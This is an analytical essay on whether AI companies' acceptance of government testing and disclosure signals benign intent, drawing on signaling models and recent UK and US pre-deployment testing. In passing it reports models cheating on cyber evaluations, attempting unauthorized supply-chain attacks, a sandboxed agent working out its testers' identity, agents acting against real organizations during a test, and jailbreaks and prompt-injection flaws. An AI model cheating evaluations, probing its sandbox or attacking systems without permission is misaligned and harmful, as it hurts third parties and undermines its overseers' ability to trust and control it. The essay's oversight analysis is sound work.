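# Accepting external testing and disclosure as a signal of benign intent in AI

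## How accepting scrutiny can reveal intent

AI companies and governments sometimes let outsiders examine what they do. A company may grant pre-deployment access, letting outsiders test a model before its release. It may also publish how much computing power it uses or open internal records to auditors. States have similarly let outsiders examine nuclear sites and army maneuvers. Each of these steps means the actor must give up secrets, spend time or risk criticism. When no law requires these steps, observers tend to read them as a sign of good faith, reasoning that an actor with something to hide would have refused.

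That reasoning holds only under certain conditions. An actor with something to hide may also accept scrutiny if it expects inspectors to miss what matters or thinks a reputation for openness is worth the risk. Economists, biologists and political scientists have studied this problem, known as signaling, for half a century. Their models can help determine when accepting scrutiny is evidence of benign intent, and roughly how strong that evidence is.

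### Signals and types

An actor's *type* is the hidden trait an observer wants to learn. Here, it is whether the actor is benign or has hidden aims, which are plans or practices it conceals because outsiders would object to them. A *signal* is a visible action the actor chooses, such as admitting auditors, that observers use to judge its type. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) distinguished signals from indices, which are visible traits that nobody can change at will, such as age.

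In Spence's hiring example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Education makes neither group more productive, but each unit costs a less productive applicant 1 and a more productive applicant 1/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicant gets no education if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive applicant gets y* units if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever y* is between 1 and 2, and employers can then infer an applicant's productivity from their education.

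In a *separating outcome*, different types of actor make different choices, so the choice reveals the type. For scrutiny, this means that benign actors accept it and actors with hidden aims refuse. Spence points out that if education had cost both groups of workers the same, the result would have been a *pooling outcome*, in which everyone invested in education in the same way and employers learned nothing from it.

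Separation can leave the good type worse off than if nobody signaled. If the two groups are of equal size and nobody signals, every applicant earns the average, 1.5. With y* at 1.5, the productive applicants earn 2 but pay 0.75 for schooling, which leaves them 1.25. They still get the schooling because, without it, employers would take them for unproductive applicants and pay them 1.

A *costly signal* is an action that informs observers because it is more harmful, or less beneficial, to an actor with bad intentions than to one with good intentions. Being costly is not enough on its own. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) makes the point that, in relations between states, a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one.

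### What an actor would have to show

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay from before the US election of November 2024, spelled out what "benign" should mean for an organization that builds or uses AI. Outsiders should have high confidence in four things:

1. The organization will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable others to cause one, or keep its security so lax that thieves could take its technology and cause one.
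2. Its statements about how it evaluates and reduces risks are complete and accurate.
3. Its statements about how people use its technology, and what uses it restricts, are complete and accurate.
4. It has no current plan to harm others intentionally, and if that changed, visible signs would appear early enough for others to act.

Condition 1 is mostly about competence. A company can fail it through carelessness while being sincere in everything it publishes, so weak security doesn't by itself show bad faith. The other conditions describe *benign intent*, a narrower trait that consists of having no plan to harm third parties and making complete and accurate statements about risks, safeguards and uses. Because the statements must be complete, a company that publishes only true statements about its models can still fail conditions 2 and 3 through what it leaves out.

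Brundage deliberately left economic harm, such as workers losing their jobs to AI, out of the definition because including it would make the concept too broad to use. Even so, Brundage judged the standard to be far higher than any pre-deployment testing in the industry had met at the time. It is hard to meet partly because AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can serve harmless and harmful ends. Inspections can fail even for much simpler technologies such as cars, as when Volkswagen deceived emissions inspectors.

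### Which costs carry information

Costly signals came into AI policy largely through *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' release of large language models. Its categories come from international relations. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to make their word credible. They can tie their hands, so that they suffer later if they go back on it, or sink costs, which they incur immediately whatever happens. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) separated two questions that this distinction combines, namely when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Each question has two possible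 answers, which gives four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Example for AI from the CSET report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only for breaking its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for AI chips in data centers |
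| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in more interpretable models |

Quek also ran experiments on how people react to each of the four mechanisms. All four raised a sender's credibility when costs were high, but only the reducible kind did when costs were low. These results show which signals people believe, but not whether that belief is warranted.

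In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) modeled a state that is on its way to overwhelming power through AI and wants to convince a rival that it will not abuse that power. They proved that sunk costs cannot separate a restrained state from an aggressive one, partly because the aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail in the same way.

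Accepting scrutiny combines two kinds of signal. The actor bears the staff time, the delay and the risk of leaks whatever its aims, so these work like sunk or installment costs. The danger of exposure affects only an actor with something to hide, which makes it similar to tied hands. Almost everything that acceptance can reveal about intent comes from this danger of exposure.

One of the CSET report's corporate examples is easy to misread. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site, the report says that the AI company Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, and so showed that it was willing to avoid a rush that cuts corners. Holding back a product certainly costs revenue, but it does so whatever the motive, and a company whose product was simply not ready would have looked much the same from outside. The delay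 is informative only if a company that worries about a race minds waiting less than its competitors do. That is plausible, but the delay itself cannot establish it.

Toner sat on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, when the report came out in October 2023. According to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), Toner later said that the comparison enraged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that he lied to other directors to get her off the board. By her account, the board was already discussing his removal. It dismissed him that November, but he returned after staff threatened to leave. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Whatever the truth of the dispute, a favorable reading of one company's signals was evidently valuable, so actors with hidden aims have reason to seek one too.

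### A small model

Suppose an actor that accepts scrutiny gains trust worth V, in the form of customers, lighter regulation or a less nervous rival, and loses c through leaks, delay and criticism. Refusing brings neither gain nor loss, so a benign actor accepts if V > c.

An actor with hidden aims runs one more risk. With *detection probability* p, the chance that the inspection would find a hidden aim if there were one, it suffers a further loss L. It accepts only if

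V > c + pL.

Suppose an actor gains V = 10 by accepting scrutiny, loses c = 4 by undergoing it, and loses another L = 30 if inspectors find a hidden aim. A benign actor gains 6 overall, so it accepts. If inspectors find a hidden aim with probability p, an actor that has one expects to gain 6 − 30p, so it accepts if p is below 0.2. At p = 0.1 it expects to gain 3, so both types accept and acceptance doesn't distinguish them, which is called pooling. At p = 0.3 it expects to lose 3, so it refuses. The types separate only if p exceeds 0.2.

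The general threshold is (V − c)/L, where V is the value of trust to an actor with hidden aims. Trust may well be worth more to this actor than to a benign one, because it also lets the actor continue its hidden plan. If V is 20, the threshold rises to 16/30, or about 0.53. Inspectors would then need a better than even chance of success before an actor's decision to let them in revealed anything about its intent.

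The loss L matters as much as p. Suppose L is only 5, because the scandal would pass in a week or because no regulator has the power to act. The threshold in the first example becomes 6/5, which is higher than any probability can be, so the actor would accept even an inspection that was certain to expose it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) contains a closely related result for networks in which AI agents advertise their abilities to one another. When agents lose nothing by making claims, reliable and unreliable agents make the same ones. A separating outcome, in which their claims differ, becomes possible once an agent loses more by overclaiming than it gains. If agents can discard their identities and start again, nobody can increase that loss, and the problem may have no solution within the network's own rules.

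### Shared costs, partial access and honest refusals

When p is zero, both types in the first example decide by comparing V with c, and raising c from 4 to 9 changes neither decision. So the weeks a company's engineers spent helping testers don't distinguish it from a company with hidden aims, which would have spent them too.

A shared cost can help indirectly. At c = 9 the threshold falls to 1/30, because an actor with only 1 left to gain will not take even a small risk. But the benign actor is then also close to refusing, and if trust is worth 10 to it and 20 to the actor with hidden aims, the effect can reverse. Suppose c is 12 and p is 0.1. The benign actor refuses because 10 is less than 12. The actor with hidden aims accepts because its gain of 20 exceeds its total expected cost of 15, so acceptance would be evidence of hidden aims.

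Partial scrutiny, meaning inspection limited to certain models, sites, times or questions, weakens the signal by lowering p. Suppose testers given the right model would find a hidden aim six times in ten, which is above both thresholds. If they see one model in four, drawn at random, p drops to 0.15, below both. If the company chooses the model, p can fall close to zero. Brundage describes this case, in which a lab deceptively selects which model its auditors see. Narrow access also burdens the company less, and lowering c from 4 to 2 raises the threshold in the first example from 0.2 to about 0.27. Restricting access therefore makes detection less likely while raising the level of detection needed.

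The same selectivity affects written disclosure. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that suppliers can curate model cards (the fact sheets developers publish with a model) and benchmark scores to show strengths and hide limitations. A formal right to oversee doesn't guarantee a high p either. In an interview reported by Hetzner, Toner said that OpenAI's board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but the board had far more authority over the company than any outside tester has.

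As a remedy, Brundage proposes adding a source of detection that the inspected party does not control. Whistleblowers anywhere in the world would earn a bounty for reporting false claims of benignness, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for tips about financial fraud. An employee who knows about the second model could then report it even if the auditors never ask about it. Brundage adds that the scheme would need careful design, since bounties could also tempt people to leak sensitive technology or stage the misconduct they report.

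Refusal is weaker evidence of bad intent than it looks, because a benign actor also refuses when c exceeds V. A small company whose whole lead depends on one training method might put its loss from a leak at 12 and the value of trust at 10, and turn auditors away even though its intentions are good. States face a similar problem, called the transparency-security trade-off, when the information that would prove compliance would also help an attacker. Yoder finds this problem in most gestures of reassurance between states. Arms reductions and economic interdependence expose even a peaceful state to third parties, so peaceful states hold back, and hostile states then need only match those modest gestures to look peaceful.

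### When faking is hard

In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Sarita Rosenstock (2023) uses evolutionary game theory, in which signals acquire their meaning from how a population uses them over time. Rosenstock uses the term "beneficence signaling" for all the ways AI developers can express that their technology and their way of developing it are good for society. Examples include agreeing to independent audits and issuing a statement of ethical principles, although such statements are informative only if the companies that issue them behave differently from those that don't.

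Some signals are hard to fake because sending them requires the quality they advertise. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator has to be agile to do it. Harmless frogs, however, copy the bright colors of poisonous ones. Where faking is possible, Rosenstock argues, a burden on sending the signal can also keep it reliable, provided it does not weigh too heavily on honest senders. The evidence is a mathematical model that Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor published in 2018. Players repeatedly face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats, and a player who has cheated can apologize. Cooperation evolved either when apologies were hard to fake or when apologizing lowered the player's payoff, and either property could substitute for the other.

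Repetition explains why this result differs from the finding that a shared cost separates nobody. An insincere player cheats again and has to apologize again, so even when each apology has the same cost for everyone, the insincere player's total cost is much larger. Rosenstock notes that the result depends on the same players meeting often enough and on some of them being willing to accept apologies.

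Repetition can help inspectors in a similar way. Take three inspections, each costing 1 and each with an independent one-in-ten chance of finding a hidden aim. Together they cost 3 and have about a 0.27 chance of finding it. With V = 10 and L = 30, the threshold is about 0.23, so an actor with hidden aims that would have agreed to one inspection refuses the series. If each inspection cost 4 instead, the series would cost 12, and the benign actor would refuse as well. Repeated low-cost inspections can therefore distinguish benign actors from those with hidden aims where a single inspection of the same quality cannot. This depends on the inspections being independent, because three inspections of the same staged material are hardly better than one.

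Rosenstock also doubts that intent is the right target, because nobody can detect an intention. Observers can detect only behavior in a context, and the people who draft a company's sincere statement of principles may not be the people who decide what the company does. This objection is fair, but it doesn't refute the model, which requires only that actors differ in what they stand to lose from inspection and that observers can't see this difference. It is still a reason not to treat a company as though it had a single mind.

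### How far belief should move

How much an observer should learn from acceptance depends on how many actors of each type accept. Call the prior belief that the actor is benign π, the share of benign actors that accept b, and the share of actors with hidden aims that accept a. Bayes' rule gives the belief after acceptance:

πb / (πb + (1 − π)a).

In one example, an observer initially believes there is a 50% chance that an actor is benign, and every benign actor accepts scrutiny. If all actors with hidden aims accept too, seeing an actor accept leaves that belief at 50%. If only a quarter of them accept, it raises the belief to 80%. This second case can happen in the small model when p is 0.3 and trust is worth 20 to a quarter of the actors with hidden aims and 10 to the rest. That quarter accepts and the rest refuse.

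The conclusion also depends on the observer's starting belief. An observer who thought the actor only 20% likely to be benign would move to 50% on the same facts, so a suspicious rival and a friendly regulator can both reason correctly from one audit and still disagree. If some benign actors refuse, acceptance and refusal both become weaker evidence. If half of benign actors and a quarter of the others accept, acceptance raises a 50% prior to 67% and refusal lowers it to 40%.

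The argument so far concerns only the choice to accept inspection, and what the inspection finds is separate evidence. Suppose there are 100 benign actors and 100 with hidden aims, trust is worth 20 to the second group, and p is 0.5, just below the threshold at which they would refuse. All 200 accept, so acceptance does not distinguish the two groups. The inspectors then expose 50 of the actors with hidden aims. An actor with a clean report is now benign with probability 100/150, or 67%, up from 50%, and the whole increase comes from the inspection.

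If p rises to 0.6, every actor with hidden aims refuses, the inspectors find nothing, and acceptance alone shows that an actor has no hidden aims. An inspection may therefore find few problems because it deterred the actors it would have exposed, but a poor inspection also produces clean reports. An observer cannot distinguish the two by the number of problems found without some independent estimate of p.

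Real cases are harder than this because outsiders have to guess at V, c and L. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and from companies in other countries. An organization's type can also change. A new chief executive or government may take over an organization that was benign when it was inspected, which is why Brundage's fourth condition requires visible warning of a change. Patell and Guest show formally that the mere prospect of such a change can spoil an otherwise effective signal.

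Finally, rewarding acceptance can make it a weaker signal of intent. Rosenstock invokes Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the small model, the signal weakens when V, the value of acceptance, rises. Suppose that large customers begin to demand an outside audit and V rises from 10 to 16 for everyone. The threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so an inspection with p at 0.3 no longer deters actors with hidden aims. An observer then learns less from an actor's acceptance, even though the inspectors are as good as before.

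Judging a real case of accepted scrutiny comes down to four questions:

- What did the actor open?
- What did opening it cost?
- What stayed closed?
- Would an actor with hidden aims have accepted the same terms?

The answers to the first and third questions give an estimate of p, and the answer to the second gives c. The last question is the hardest because it also requires judging how much trust was worth to such an actor and how exposure would have affected that actor.

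## Government testing of unreleased models in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests AI models before their release. The British one opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. The American one began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, in the autumn of 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Unlike the European Commission, which has a legal power to evaluate models, these two bodies need companies' consent, so a company's agreement is a possible signal of its intent.

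### From a summit promise to signed agreements

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments and developers agreed on testing to help manage the risks of new models. The agreement was not binding, and governments gained access to models slowly. The UK AI Safety Institute announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. In June, Anthropic disclosed that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch, and MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* still described this as a "rare move".

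It was also unclear how much access the institute had. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred that the access was as shallow as possible, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. The model's fact sheet also described the techniques for getting around its refusals as internal to the company. The inference relies on Anthropic's silence, but the worry behind it is sound, because testers with shallow access can miss a dangerous ability that users, who have much more time, later discover.

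The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic reached formal agreements with the US institute that August, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. The two institutes published a joint report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and another on OpenAI's o1 in December.

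The Trump administration at first scrapped AI security reviews that it considered too burdensome. Cybersecurity Dive attributes the administration's reversal to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic declared too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software vulnerabilities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the administration's priorities.

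On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that invited companies to let the government review their models before release and told officials to write a testing framework by August. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI agreed within days. Meta had not signed an agreement by late June. According to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, the White House publicly urged Meta to follow its competitors.

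Such pressure makes a signature less informative. In the small model of acceptance, refusing carried no penalty. If refusing brings a penalty R, such as a public rebuke or worse relations with officials, an actor with hidden aims accepts whenever p is below (V + R − c)/L. With V = 10, c = 4 and L = 30, an R of 6 raises that threshold from 0.2 to 0.4. The government gets more models to test, which may well matter more to it than a clear signal, but observers learn less about each company that joins.

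### What testers receive and what stays closed

In September 2025 OpenAI described the access it had given UK AISI to test its safeguards against biological misuse. The institute received non-public prototypes of safeguards, "helpful-only" versions of models with certain guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological risks. OpenAI also switched off some protections for the institute and let it read the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of the AI models OpenAI uses as safety monitors.

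If an ordinary model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, testers learn that a safeguard works, but not whether the model could do so without the safeguard. A helpful-only version lets them test that separately. Seeing a monitor's reasoning lets testers find its blind spots much faster than by trial and error. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from across the government can take part in the tests, some of which may take place in classified settings.

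The institutes have also begun to test more than the models. In July 2026, UK AISI described how its staff attack the internal monitors of frontier AI companies to see what goes undetected.

A company can release a model whatever the testers find, and NIST speaks only of "voluntary product improvements". A government may have other ways to stop a release. Earlier in 2026, Washington barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, which did not require a testing agreement. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit testing organization with no such power. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to findings but dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act at all. Developers may take findings from governments more seriously than those from a private organization.

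Testers also have no general right to publish. UK AISI regularly reports on models by name, but the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In late July, a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still appeared on UK AISI's site. The assessment found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

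CAISI has tested some advanced models that remain unreleased, but the announced terms don't require a developer to list every model it has or to say which ones its own staff use. This is the most important gap for judging intent, because a lab could deceive its auditors by selecting the model they see, as Brundage described.

### Tests, findings and repairs

The US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet covers biological and cyber abilities, software and AI development, and safeguards. To test the safeguards, the US institute used public jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and had another AI model grade the answers. According to the institutes' summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, these jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases, much as earlier research had found with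 other companies' models.

Anthropic released the model on October 22, 2024, and the institutes published their findings on November 19. Anthropic learned of the weakness before the public did, and people used the model for four weeks before they could read about it. Anthropic continued to work with both institutes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, since a company that wanted only praise might have stopped. But competitors' models had the same weakness, so the report can't have embarrassed Anthropic much.

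In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a browser and other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI reported that the testers found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined these flaws with text that hijacks the agent when the agent reads it could have taken over the computer session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

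The British tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards began in May 2025, covered both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and were still going on in September because the two sides had chosen not to tie them to a single launch. Anthropic had the British and American institutes attack successive versions of the filters it uses to stop jailbreaks. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company says the findings helped it strengthen its tools against misuse. NIST also credits the tests with security improvements at both companies.

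Other tests measure what a model can do without restrictions. In spring 2026 UK AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a series of hacking tasks, including simulated multi-step attacks. It was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. In September the institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Such attacks reach their victims through software they rely on.

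These results also show why the detection probability p is hard to estimate. In July 2026 the institute said that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. The institute also found that a model scores differently when testers allow it more computing power, so a test with little computing power can make a model look weaker than it is. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart spends, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). It also has no permanent director, after one was hired and fired within days in April and the next resigned after a few months.

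Government tests of unreleased models can expose false statements about safeguards, because the testers can try to break the safeguards themselves. They can sometimes also expose false statements about what a model can do. But they examine the model, not the people who run the company, so even more tests with more funding would not reveal a plan to misuse a model that the testers never receive.

### What testing costs a company

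Delay is the hardest burden of testing to measure, because companies and institutes seldom say how many days a test adds to a launch. Testing need not delay a launch at all. OpenAI's arrangement with UK AISI runs alongside its product work, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the institutes published their findings. Testing also takes staff time. OpenAI says its engineers did special work to give the British testers deeper and more secure access.

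Leaks are a more serious risk. A helpful-only model is dangerous in the wrong hands, and sharing it puts a copy, or a way to use one, outside the company's own defenses and behind the testers' imperfect ones. In April 2026 UK AISI reported running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agent from learning about or affecting the outside world. Despite precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Although the agent learned the testers' secrets rather than a company's, a company deciding whether to share its models would reasonably consider the result.

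Later that summer, the institute itself disclosed a worse failure. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. In October, the institute published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. By then it had tightened the security of its tests, and it said that more work remained. A company that shares a model therefore runs some risk that the test will do harm and that the company will be named in the incident report.

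The remaining drawback for companies is bad publicity, though test results can also help them. OpenAI presumably disliked the report that GPT-6 Astra attempted more unauthorized attacks than its predecessors. But the institute had also called GPT-5.5 one of the strongest models it had tested on its cyber tasks, which a company can use as advertising. In the United States, an end to public reports removes most of this drawback, along with much of the loss L that a company with something to hide would fear.

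### Why a careless company might sign too

In return for accepting testing, a company gains expertise that it would struggle to buy. Anthropic points to governments' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling (working out who might attack a system and how). Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies cannot evaluate risks to national security and public safety on their own. Any company would want government testers to find a security flaw before a thief does, whether or not it is honest with the public.

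The agreements may also help a company's dealings with government. NIST describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. The announcement includes no promise of contracts, but a company that hopes to sell to federal agencies has good reason to be on friendly terms with the people who assess its product.

A company that already opens its models to testers can also argue that regulation is unnecessary. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the May agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering requiring government clearance before release. The timing doesn't show why Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed, and they must have been negotiating for some time before. But it does mean that signing was useful even to a company that didn't want to be examined.

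A careless company, one that means no harm but skimps on safety work, would therefore probably sign. It would get free help with that work and could privately fix whatever the testers found, at its own pace. For a company with hidden aims, keeping the findings private reduces L, and in the small model a low enough L makes testing worth accepting even when exposure is certain.

By May 2026 five rival American developers had agreements with CAISI. If they differ in care or honesty, having an agreement doesn't show it. The terms each company accepts are a more promising signal, because a company that overstates its safeguards has more to fear from testers who can read its monitors' reasoning than from testers with an ordinary account. NIST says that developers frequently hand over models with reduced safeguards, but it doesn't say which developers do so. A list of what each developer shared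 would be more useful to an observer than the list of signatories.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This is better evidence of good faith than a signature, because a stronger examiner raises p, and a company that relied on weak inspection would want to keep it weak. It is not conclusive, because a company may also prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator with the power to punish.

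### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

On August 3, 2026, a White House official said the White House had finished the framework that the June order called for, a set of voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, noted that this came days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official did not say how the government would measure the models or report the results. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not released the framework or a starting date.

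The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is usually wary of regulation, objected to the secrecy. Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that an outside evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims. A secret evaluation cannot do this, because nobody outside knows which companies it covers, what criteria the evaluators apply or whether they are competent. People may suspect that a company passed because it had political connections or failed because it lacked them. Secret evaluations also give no assurance to researchers who worry about AI safety.

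Londoño accepts that some details should stay classified because they could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Keeping the test questions secret also helps preserve p, since a company that knows them can train its model to pass. Neither reason justifies hiding everything. Londoño proposes narrow restrictions on dangerous information and would make public the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria.

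The small model supports roughly that division. Keeping the questions secret makes an inspection harder to cheat, but keeping the results secret reduces the consequences of failing it. Criteria fall between the two, because a detailed enough criterion is almost a question. But UK AISI's reports on named models show that an institute can publish general findings without giving the test away. Devin Lynch, a former cyber policy official at the White House, had made a similar demand in May, writing that CAISI would need to "define, and publish, what it's testing for".

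Secrecy also means outsiders have to trust that the testers are independent, and that independence came into question that autumn. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, ABC News reported. Critics feared that officials would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published results outsiders would find it hard to tell whether findings had been softened.

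Hale (2026) reported in September, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued over the missing documents. The two sides reached an agreement that month. In November, however, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the broader complaint that the public should not have to accept AI's results on "institutional faith" alone.

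### Washington interrupts British access

In September 2026 the same White House office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute. Anthropic had said only that the model was available to some American organizations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

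Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported the official explanation, which was that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were safe before partners received the models. That is a reasonable aim if a new model can find flaws in software that the government uses. The official quoted by Politico also gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". The British institute's recent incident might have added to the security concern, although the official didn't mention it.

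Neither reason reflects OpenAI's or Anthropic's intentions. But to outsiders, a company that follows such a request looks much like one that refuses to cooperate. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, clearly explained the White House's role, but the subheading still said that Anthropic had "declined to submit a model" for the second time in a month.

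An observer who overlooks a possible government block can misjudge a company that withholds its model. Suppose that, if free to choose, 90% of benign companies and 60% of companies with hidden aims would share their models. By Bayes' rule, an observer who starts with a 50% belief that a company is benign should lower it to 20% if the company refuses to share. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a government has blocked sharing, and the observer can't tell whether it has. A benign company then withholds its model 55% of the time and one with hidden aims 70% of the time, so seeing a model withheld should lower the belief only to 44%. Seeing a model shared should still raise the belief to 60%, as before.

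Once the request was public, even the fall to 44% was too large, because observers knew why the models had not arrived. They could not know whether the companies minded. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. A company with something to hide might welcome an order that spared it an inspection, and would have no reason to say so.

The British testers lost time to test the models before release and, presumably, access to the special versions that only a developer can provide. They could still evaluate these models after their release, as they regularly do with other public models. An interruption also weakens the benefit of repeated inspections, which deter an actor with hidden aims only if it expects the next one to happen.

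On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain, which was preparing to press for tougher security measures and international regulation. If a company now withholds a new model from the British institute, that is again more likely to be its own decision.

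## Publishing how much computing power is used, and for what

Government testers see only the models that a developer gives them. Outsiders could look for others by examining how the developer uses its computing power, or *compute*. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips weeks or months, so a full account of a company's chip use could reveal a model it never mentioned. It could also show how much compute goes to making models safe and how much to making them more capable.

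### What outsiders and rivals learn

Engineers measure the computing power used in a training run by counting arithmetic operations. A rough estimate is six times the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). OpenAI's GPT-3, published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. More computing power generally makes a model more capable. If a company reports a run ten times larger than any before it, outsiders know to ask about the resulting model, even if no product has been released.

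An unmentioned model is harder to find from a company-wide total. Denain and Wu (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing trends, estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. A secret model that cost as much as all those final runs combined would account for only a ninth of the $4.5 billion, so only a breakdown by project could expose it.

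The computing power a company reports for safety and for capability work depends partly on how it classifies its research. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could honestly count that research as either.

Rivals can also use these figures. Anyone who knows a model's operations and parameters can use the formula to calculate the amount of training data, which is part of the recipe. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns which experiments worked could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. A total alone reveals much less than that. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post for the blog Noahpinion, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that most leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand the industry's general technical measures.

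Some rivals also see how much an AI company spends on computing power, because they supply it. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warns that these suppliers may gain insight into its business and compute needs, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

### From GPT-3 to silence

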